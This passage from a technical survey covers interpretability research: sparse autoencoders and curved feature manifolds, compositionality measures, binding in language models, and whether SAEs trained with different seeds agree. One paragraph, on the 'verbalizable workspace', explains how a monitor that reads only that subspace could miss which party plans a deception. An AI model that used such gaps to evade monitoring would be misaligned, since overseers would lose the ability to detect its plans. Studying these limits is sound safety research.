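$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; d_1 + \sin\theta\; d_2$$

Neither latent has a simple meaning alone, but together they give the position on the circle.

Now suppose that a mapping has seven evenly spaced directions and can activate only one at a time. Neighbouring directions are 51.4 degrees apart, so a point halfway between two of them is 25.7 degrees from each. Even with the best possible strength for the active latent, the error at that point is

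$$\sin\frac{\pi}{7} \approx 0.43$$

or 43% of the radius. The average squared error over the circle is only about 0.06, so the explained variance is 94%. A mapping can thus score well while reducing a continuous concept to seven categories. To get the largest error below 0.1, it would need 32 directions.

If two neighbouring latents can be active together, seven directions also reconstruct the circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them. An ordinary SAE, whose latents cannot be negative, could instead use the four directions $d_1$, $d_2$, $-d_1$ and $-d_2$. But the L1 penalty is lower with seven directions. Averaged over the circle, the latents sum to about 1.07 with seven directions and 1.27 with four, and the sum keeps falling towards 1 as directions are added. The penalty therefore encourages an SAE with spare latents to split the circle into more and more pieces.

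### Capture, shattering and dilution

Real activations contain several concepts at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe them with an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold for concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

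An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold, as the two signed directions do for a circle. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and is rarely active with the others, as when each of seven latents represents one day of the week. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, several are active at every point, and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are forms of tiling.

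Bhalla, Fel and colleagues prove that a dictionary can capture a manifold if it contains $k$ directions that span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two of its directions have a cosine similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a circle, the limit is $1/3$. Seven directions spaced evenly around the circle exceed it, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.62. The theorem also assumes that the encoder searches for the best latents, which ordinary SAE encoders don't do.

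The researchers tested SAEs in practice on synthetic data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each 128-dimensional data point was the sum of points on four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. They measured how much of each manifold a group of latents could reconstruct when the group had no more latents than the manifold had dimensions. Reconstruction was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they became diluted. Four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, so even the best SAEs probably captured them only partly.

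On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained five kinds of SAE and again added latents to each group one at a time. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, a sign of dilution. When the manifold represented years, some latents activated on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. Examining any one of these latents would not reveal that the model arranges years along a single helix.

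### What each encoder can pick out

The kind of encoder also limits which shapes an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, analyse this by treating the encoder as a projection. It first computes a list of scores $v = Wx + c$ and then returns the nearest point in a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed latents:

$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \|\pi - v\|^2$$

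For ReLU, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every list without negative numbers, so the nearest point is the original list with each negative score set to zero. For TopK, the lists in $\mathcal{S}$ must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with an on-off decision for each latent.

The set determines where in activation space a latent can be active, and so what concepts must look like for one latent to match one concept:

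| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | A set of pyramids | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension |

TopK depends on angle because, if we ignore the offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. TopK therefore selects the same latents for two concepts whose activations differ only in length. It also fixes the number of active latents, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

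Zhang and colleagues show that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else exactly when the smallest convex region around its examples does not touch the smallest convex region around all the others. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) If temperatures lay along a straight line, "mild" would be between "cold" and "hot", and no single latent could be active for "mild" alone. If the line bends into an arc, a flat cut can separate the middle from both ends, which is why ReLU latents can tile a curve.

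Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumptions experimentally. They used the F1 score to measure how well a latent's activity matched a concept. The score is 1 if the latent is active on all examples of the concept and no others. In a two-dimensional dataset of separate clusters, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. Another dataset had five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other encoders adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

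### SpaDE and its limits

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE without these two limitations, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, or SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in activation space instead of a direction. The score is the negative squared distance from the activation to the prototype, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and the allowed latents are non-negative and sum to 1:

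$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \|x - w_1\|^2, \dots, -\lambda \|x - w_m\|^2\big)$$

Sparsemax projects the scores onto this set by subtracting the same number from each and replacing negative results with zero. For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 3, the scores are $-0.1$, $-0.5$ and $-3$. Subtracting $-0.8$ from each and replacing the negative result with zero gives latents of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the second squared distance were 1.5, only the first latent would be active. The number of active latents can therefore vary, and each latent covers a region around its prototype.

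SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test and on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On activations from the vision network DINOv2 for ten classes of photograph, SpaDE's latents matched the classes better than the other three SAEs' latents did, and matched a few classes perfectly.

All these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, since each word has one part of speech and each photograph one class. SpaDE is less suitable when an activation is a sum of several concepts. If an activation contains both a day of the week and a month, a prototype near it has to represent a combination, such as "Monday in March". Covering every combination takes 84 prototypes, while 19 directions are enough if each day and each month has its own. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues prove that prototypes that cover the sums generally cannot lie close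 to the manifolds of the separate concepts. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the five standard kinds of SAE.

### Grouping directions in advance

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, keep the sum but change what the penalty counts. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the latents into blocks of $b$ latents each, and the ideal objective is

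$$\tfrac12 \|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks})$$

This penalty follows from a prior, much as the L1 penalty follows from a Laplace distribution. Each block is usually off, and when it is on, every position within a ball of fixed radius is equally likely. Switching on a concept therefore increases the penalty, but moving along its manifold does not. A circle needs only one block of two signed latents, and splitting it into pieces no longer lowers the penalty. The axes inside a block remain arbitrary because rotating them does not change the penalty, so a person has to interpret the block as a whole.

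On synthetic mixtures of manifolds, blocks explained 93 to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The researchers generated these data from the model that the blocks assume, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption holds. On the vision network DINOv3, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. Earlier researchers had identified a family of neurons in the older network Inception v1 that each detect curves at one orientation. Fel and colleagues found that these neurons all read from one continuous manifold.

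*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training can spread a concept over several blocks even when one block has room for its manifold.

### Regrouping latents afterwards

Defenders of single directions can reply that interpretability methods don't need to model curved geometry directly. If an SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, its latents must preserve the geometry, and researchers can reassemble the manifold later. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues accept the first point, that the latents of an accurate SAE preserve the geometry.

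Work on line breaking supports the reply. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each respond to a range of character counts, with two usually active at a time. These alone closely approximated the curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks at the latents' own directions. They call the two descriptions dual because we can describe the model's estimate either by which latents are active or by a position on the curve. They also discovered the curve through the latents. Researchers have to know which variable to look for to study a manifold directly, whereas an SAE can reveal one that nobody expected.

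But the latents have to be regrouped correctly. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their directions, which was enough to find the circle of weekdays. This can fail because the directions that capture a manifold may be perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues instead use joint activity. They record only whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

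$$\log p(s) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \text{constant}$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relation between latents $i$ and $j$, controlling for all the others. Couplings are positive between latents that capture a manifold together and negative between latents that shatter it, because when one of the latter is active the others are not. A method that grouped only latents that are active together would miss the latents that shatter a manifold. But a negative coupling doesn't prove that two latents share a manifold, since latents for French text and for computer code may also exclude each other. The researchers therefore check that the activity of each group is low-dimensional.

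One study compared five ways of grouping nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, both separated the three concepts clearly, but similarity between the latents' directions did not. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

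These results show that regrouping can work, but the test was small and used only nine hand-picked latents. The method is also least reliable under dilution, where the couplings within a group have mixed signs. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found this condition in Llama. They call regrouping a workaround until better mappings exist.

Even when regrouping succeeds, researchers may have to interpret many latents before noticing that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* gives an example from open models, where SAE latents again respond to ranges of positions in a line, but automatically written labels often don't reflect the latents' role in counting.

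## The case for compositionality

Regrouping latents would be easier if the mapping came with a rule for how its parts fit together. Compositionality provides this rule by making the code for a whole a fixed, simple function of the codes for its parts. We can then use the parts and the rule to predict combinations that never appeared in the data.

### Eleven vectors for 1,024 combinations

Suppose that ten yes-or-no concepts describe a set of pictures, such as whether there is a dog and whether anyone wears a hat. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. If the rule is addition, the activation for a combination $c$ is

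$$x(c) = a + \sum_{i=1}^{10} c_i\, \delta_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. The anchor $a$ is the activation when no concept is present, and $\delta_i$ is the change that concept $i$ makes. Eleven pictures are enough to find these vectors: one with none of the concepts and ten with one concept each. The other 1,013 activations follow. For example,

$$x(\text{dog, hat}) = x(\text{dog}) + x(\text{hat}) - a$$

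Without a rule for combining ten concepts that can each be present or absent, we would need a separate vector for each of the 1,024 combinations. If we instead added up a base vector, a vector for each concept present and a correction for each pair of them, we would need $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ vectors, so a representation can be partly compositional.

Such predictions are informative because they can fail. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests them on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of numbers. Taking the activation for (2, 1, 7), subtracting the one for (3, 1, 0) and adding the one for (3, 5, 0) should give the activation for (2, 5, 7). In such tests, the activation nearest to the result was the predicted one 99.2% of the time.

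### Two measures

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a general measure called tree reconstruction error. It requires that we already know how each input $x_i$ divides into parts. We choose a rule of combination and then search for the codes $\eta$ of the parts that best reproduce the real representations:

$$\mathrm{TRE} = \min_\eta\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{distance}\big(\Psi(x_i),\, \hat\Psi_\eta(x_i)\big)$$

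Here $\Psi(x_i)$ is the network's representation and $\hat\Psi_\eta(x_i)$ is the one the rule builds from the parts. The error is zero if the rule holds exactly.

We have to restrict the rule in advance. If every input has its own division into parts, we can define the rule as a list of the right answers for each combination, and the error will always be zero. Unrestricted mappings cause the same problem for causal abstraction.

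Andreas tested the measure on vectors for two-word phrases, with addition as the rule. The error was low for "application form" and "polo shirt" and high for "lip service" and "nest egg", whose meanings do not follow from their words. The error had a correlation of $-0.34$ with human ratings of compositionality, which is modest but in the expected direction. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the measure to language models by taking the codes of the parts from the model and fitting only the rule.

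A low error can also be trivial, because a network's representations are easy to reconstruct if they are all identical. Andreas saw this in 100 pairs of networks that learned to send each other messages about objects. Pairs whose languages had lower error had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new objects, but they also tended to perform worse overall. In some pairs, the speaker sent the same message every time.

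Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, avoid this by also requiring that the representation express a lot. They use Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something, and define

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}$$

where $Z$ is the full set of representations and $W$ describes each one as a "sentence" of discrete symbols. The sentences are the ones that compress $Z$ best, so nobody has to specify the parts. The denominator is the length of the program once we have the sentences, which covers the rule and the correction of any errors.

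A vocabulary of ten words gives 1,000 three-word sentences. If each sentence has an arbitrary vector, the program must list all 1,000 vectors. If a rule instead joins the vectors of a sentence's three words end to end, the program needs only ten vectors and a short instruction, so the denominator is much smaller. A constant representation scores low because the numerator is small.

In another communication game, Elmoznino and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way scored 1, the lowest possible value, which means that knowing the messages did not shorten the description. The score rose when the researchers periodically reset the networks and taught them the previous generation's language. This procedure favours languages that are easy to learn.

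The shortest program is uncomputable, so researchers can only estimate the score. For trained networks, Elmoznino and colleagues estimated it only with sentences given in advance. The definition also assumes discrete parts, so a smooth curve of temperatures would score low however simple its shape, although Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a continuous version is possible.

### Additive decoders

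Neither measure yet provides a practical way to discover the parts of an unfamiliar network. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved that compositionality can identify parts under certain conditions. They divide the latents into blocks, one for each object, and require the decoder to add up one contribution from each block:

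$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

A picture of two balls on a black background has this form, since it is the sum of two pictures with one ball each.

To see how this rules out mixtures, suppose that the true factors are $z_1 = u + v$ and $z_2 = u - v$, where $u$ and $v$ are latents that each mix the two. If one pixel has brightness $z_1^2$, then in terms of the mixed latents it is

$$(u+v)^2 = u^2 + 2uv + v^2$$

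A function of $u$ plus a function of $v$ cannot produce the term $2uv$, so an additive decoder cannot use the mixed latents. But if every pixel depended linearly on the factors, this term would not appear, and the mixed latents would fit equally well. A pixel with brightness $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ would not rule out the mixed latents either, because it equals $2u^2 + 2v^2$.

The theorem therefore requires the true decoder to be "sufficiently nonlinear", so that such cancellations cannot happen in every pixel. It also requires perfect reconstruction, the right number of latents, and factors whose possible values form one connected region. Different values of a block must produce different contributions. The learned blocks then match the true ones, apart from their order and a relabelling of the values within each block. The factors may be strongly correlated, which ICA does not allow.

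The theorem requires nonlinearity. An ordinary SAE's decoder is additive but linear, so additivity does not help choose between dictionaries and sparsity has to do so. The mixture of curved manifolds that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe is both additive and nonlinear, but the theorem does not cover cases where the number of parts varies from input to input, as it does in text.

The theorem's other guarantee concerns new combinations. Lachapelle and colleagues trained decoders on pictures of two balls that moved up and down but were never both in the upper half. An additive decoder can still produce the missing pictures, since

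$$f(\text{high, high}) = f(\text{high, low}) + f(\text{low, high}) - f(\text{low, low})$$

On these unseen pictures, additive decoders scored 89.5% and unrestricted ones 73.7% on how well their latents matched the balls' true heights. When the balls could also move sideways and their positions were correlated, the scores on ordinary pictures were 99.9% and 78.1%. The researchers had to leave out pictures in which one ball hid part of the other, because such a picture is not the sum of its parts.

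### Interaction asymmetry

Real objects hide, shade and reflect one another. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow for some of this. Their principle is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. A car can move without changing the street, but its front half cannot move without its back half. They define complexity by order:

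| Highest order allowed between concepts | What this permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each concept affects different pixels | Two animals that never overlap |
| 1 | Effects on the same pixel add up | Two lamps that light the same wall |
| 2 | One concept can change the size of another's effect | A lamp's brightness multiplied by a wall's reflectivity |

Order 0 is the condition that Matthes and colleagues use in their simplest theorem, and order 1 gives additive decoders. At order $n$, the decoder is a sum of separate contributions plus a polynomial of degree at most $n$ in the latents:

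$$f(z) = \sum_k f_k(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha| \le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha$$

The parts of a single concept must interact at order $n+1$ or above. A learned model's latents are divided into blocks called slots, each meant for one concept. If the model put the two halves of a car into separate slots, it could not reproduce their complex interaction, so its pictures would be wrong. The constraint therefore identifies whole concepts. It also determines unseen combinations, because a polynomial's values in a small region fix its values everywhere.

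Brady and colleagues proved both results for orders 0, 1 and 2 and expect them to hold for higher orders. They again assume an invertible, smooth process and a connected set of training examples, along with a condition that prevents the effects of different concepts from being redundant.

To test the idea, they trained an autoencoder with two penalties, one on pixels that depend on more than one slot and one on the amount of information in the latents. One of their scores reaches 100% when each pixel depends on a single slot. On pictures of simple shapes, this score rose from 57.0% without penalties to 95.0% with both. But the information penalty alone gave 92.8%, so most of the improvement did not come from the constraint on interactions. On scenes with shadows and reflections, the score with both penalties was 83.8%. A stricter type of decoder scored 95.3% but failed to reproduce the reflections.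 The experiments did not test new combinations.

### What reliable generalisation requires

These theorems start from a compositional process and ask what a model can recover. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the opposite end. They suppose that simple readouts already work on every combination of concepts, and ask what the activations must look like. They make three demands:

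- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concepts, some point in activation space makes the readouts report exactly that combination.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on a permitted subset of the combinations are right on all of them.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Their main theorem covers yes-or-no concepts and linear readouts trained by gradient descent with the usual classification loss. The permitted subsets are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those made up of an anchor and one change to each concept, as in the example with eleven pictures. If the three demands hold, the activations must be sums of one vector per concept, and the changes $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ for any two concepts must be perpendicular.

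In this kind of training, if a flat boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent is known to approach the one farthest from the nearest examples. The proof combines this result with stability to show that all the training examples are equally far from that boundary. Changing the concept that the boundary separates must therefore move the activation straight across it by a fixed distance, while changing any other concept moves the activation parallel to it. These fixed, perpendicular steps give the additive structure.

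A case with two concepts shows what goes wrong without right angles. Suppose that the activations are additive, but with 60 degrees between the two changes:

$$x(0,0) = (0,\,0), \quad x(1,0) = (1,\,0), \quad x(0,1) = (0.5,\,0.87), \quad x(1,1) = (1.5,\,0.87)$$

If we train a readout for the first concept on the first three points, it classifies the fourth correctly. If we leave out $x(0,1)$ instead, the best boundary is the vertical line halfway between $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The missing point lies on this line, so the readout cannot classify it. With a 90-degree angle, both training sets would give the same boundary, and both readouts would classify their missing point correctly.

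The theorem gives a reason to expect linear representations, but it assumes linear readouts. It also requires that training on any permitted training set produce the same probabilities, an ideal that real models may not meet.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that $k$ concepts need at least $k$ dimensions, no matter how many values each concept has. Their bound assumes that every combination must be readable, so it doesn't rule out superposition, which works because most combinations never occur.

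They then examined three families of vision models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. On three datasets with known concepts, sums of one vector per concept explained 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Changes to different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

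Models with more additive activations were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This agrees with the theory, but better models could score higher on both measures for other reasons. The researchers calculated explained variance only within the directions that the readouts use, so the result is little evidence about the rest of the activation.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

A list of the concepts in a picture does not record which property belongs to which object. This is the binding problem. Adding concept vectors together cannot solve it, because "red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle" are sums of the same four vectors. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that addition is a good way to represent unordered sets, and groups most of the proposed solutions to the binding problem into three classes: binding with matrices, binding with tensors,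 and references from one token to another.

Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, belong to the second class. They combine fillers, such as words or colours, with roles, such as positions in a sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example of the number 3 in the role of numerator. We multiply every entry of each filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector, which gives one matrix per filler-role pair, and then add the matrices to represent the whole structure.

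In the example with shapes, let the colours be fillers and the shapes be roles, with red and square both $(1,0)$ and blue and circle both $(0,1)$. The two scenes become

$$\text{red square, blue circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{blue square, red circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

We find the colour of the square by multiplying the matrix by the vector for "square". The first matrix gives $(1,0)$, which is red, and the second gives $(0,1)$, which is blue. This works for any number of roles as long as their vectors are linearly independent. The drawback is the size of the matrix, because fillers with 100 dimensions and roles with 10 need 1,000 numbers.

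*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests whether real models use such a format. It uses sentences like "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. A linear map from tensor products explained over 90% of the variance in three text embedding models, and over 60% in the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

This fit is good evidence that the activation is close to a sum of one contribution for each word in its role. It is weaker evidence that "chef" has one code that the model reuses as subject and as object. After the linear map, the approximation has the form

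$$x \approx b + M_{\text{subject}} f_{\text{actor}} + M_{\text{verb}} f_{\text{see}} + M_{\text{object}} f_{\text{chef}}$$

If the filler vectors have enough dimensions, the matrices can turn "chef" into two unrelated vectors, one for each of its roles. There would be clearer evidence of a shared code if the approximation could predict words in roles that they never filled in the data used to fit it.

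### How language models bind

Interventions give more direct evidence about the method language models use. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by a sentence saying that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations in the order the text introduces them, so "Berlin" belongs to person 2 and relation 2.

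Two to five directions in the middle layers of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B were enough to predict both numbers. Plotted along two of these directions, the activations for the places formed a grid, with one cell for each pair of numbers. The researchers then asked the models questions of the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" and shifted the relation number in the activation by one. This made the original answer less likely and the answer from the neighbouring cell more likely. Disturbing the grid's directions made answers much less accurate, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

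Order is not enough in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three ways in which a model could retrieve a bound word. They gave it two inputs:

| | Statements | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

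They copied the last token's activation from the source run into the original run. If the activation holds a position, the model should look up the second statement and answer "jam". If it holds the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to the answer, the model should answer "pie".

All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 statements, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A causal model combining all three agreed 95% with the models' predicted probabilities. So language models can bind words reliably without one fixed rule, and a mapping that assumes a single rule would miss part of the process.

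A mapping can also lose bindings that the network holds. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words and have proposed using to monitor models. A monitor needs to know who does what, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model.

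In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes could read these roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. Probes on the workspace did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size. Removing the ten most active workspace directions specifically damaged binding in only one of the models. Pushing activations along a role direction changed two of the models' answers about roles, but the effect depended on the entity's real role no more than it did with control directions. A monitor that read only the workspace could therefore list the right concepts and still fail to identify which party was planning the deception.

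### Disentangled parts, failed combinations

It would be natural to assume that a model with a separate latent for each concept can handle new combinations. Brady and colleagues cite several studies in which disentangled models failed to do so. Lachapelle and colleagues explain why their own theorem needs more than disentanglement. Suppose that a decoder computes

$$f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + g(z_1, z_2)$$

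where $g$ is zero unless both balls are in the upper half of the picture. On training pictures that never show this, the decoder is perfect and each latent follows one ball. But when both balls are high, $g$ can add anything at all. Only a restriction on the decoder, such as additivity, rules this out.

Good generalisation also does not prove that a representation follows the rule we have in mind. In the communication game that Andreas studied, two of the languages had tree reconstruction errors of 4.30 and 2.96 but earned almost the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59. The theorem by Uselis and colleagues is consistent with this because it covers only linear readouts that generalise perfectly.

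### The dispute over decoders

*Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, December 2025) argues that models without a decoder may be at a disadvantage if the guarantee depends on restricting one. It compares two ways to perceive a picture. A generative method learns a decoder that produces pictures from latents, and perceives a picture by finding the latents that would produce it. A non-generative method trains an encoder to map a picture directly to latents, as the most successful current vision models do.

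The constraint on a decoder concerns only how the latents interact, so it has the same form for familiar and new combinations of them. The constraint on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible pictures, including pictures the model has never seen. Brady and colleagues prove that when pictures have many more dimensions than latents, the slopes and curvatures of a correct encoder at any one point can be almost anything. A designer therefore has no general formula to impose on the encoder in advance.

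A test of this used realistic computer-generated pictures of animals in front of backgrounds. All the models were almost perfect on familiar combinations of animal and background. On new combinations, encoders trained from scratch or with little pretraining did poorly, while SigLIP2, which had large-scale pretraining, did well.

The generative methods, search and replay, improved on this without extra data. Search starts from the encoder's guess and adjusts the latents until the decoder's image matches the real one. Replay uses the decoder to generate images of new combinations and trains the encoder on them. Both improved accuracy on new backgrounds, but only search worked for new textures, because the model had no separate texture slot for replay to recombine.

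Supporters of encoders can reply that SigLIP2 succeeded without inverting a decoder. Its large-scale pretraining data may have included similar combinations, which is why the paper's claim is about *data-efficient* perception. Even so, "required" is stronger than the evidence supports. The theorem shows that designers cannot guarantee success by constraining an encoder, but training may still find an encoder that generalises, as the authors acknowledge. When the two animals in each picture did not overlap, every encoder was almost perfect on new pairs.

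A similar gap between encoder and decoder may affect SAEs. The dictionary can rebuild any combination of its directions, but the one-step encoder may choose the wrong latents for a combination that was rare in training. If so, searching for the best latents would help, as it did when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder on synthetic data. Nobody in this debate has tested whether such a search would also help with new combinations of concepts in a language model.

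## Do the constraints single out one answer?

For each of the four constraints, theorems guarantee a single answer, but only under conditions that real activations may not meet. A direct check is to retrain the mapping with a different random seed and see whether the same parts return. Locatello and colleagues found that the seed had a large effect on beta-VAEs. For language models, most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders.

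### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the dictionary. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

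The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so anyone who studied only that SAE would have missed it.

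The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or activated more of them at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This may help explain the much higher figure in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which used L1 SAEs on GPT-2 Small. It matched 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size, though by a looser standard that compared only dictionary directions.

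Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers can achieve high consistency if they aim for it. The team trained several types of SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, choosing the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, the average similarity between paired directions was about 0.80. The gap between this figure and 42% is smaller than it looks, because 0.80 is an average similarity and 42% is a share of matched latents. If half the pairs were identical and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold.

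Song and colleagues also found that common latents were more consistent than rare ones. Latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. We would expect this from Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, under which SAEs recover the most common features first.

The two studies' results conflict on architecture, since TopK SAEs were more consistent than L1 SAEs in the second. One likely reason is that the L1 SAEs in that study had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAE types on one layer of GPT-2, using many seeds. They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

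| Type of SAE | Average number of active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. More stability did not always mean worse reconstruction, though, because JumpReLU matched the best TopK SAE's explained variance with fewer unstable latents.

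More training data makes latents more stable only up to a point. In TopK SAEs, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Good reconstruction also does not reliably show that the latents are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well, but only 29% of their latents matched those of the 500-million-token SAE by Paulo and Belrose's standard. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only slightly worse, but just 2% of the latents matched.

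### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every run gave the same answer, that answer could still depend on the number of latents the researcher chooses. Leask and colleagues asked whether any SAE size gives canonical units, meaning a unique, complete list of parts that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

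Some inserted latents improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE lacked information they carry. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already had similar latents, so the sum included the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size.

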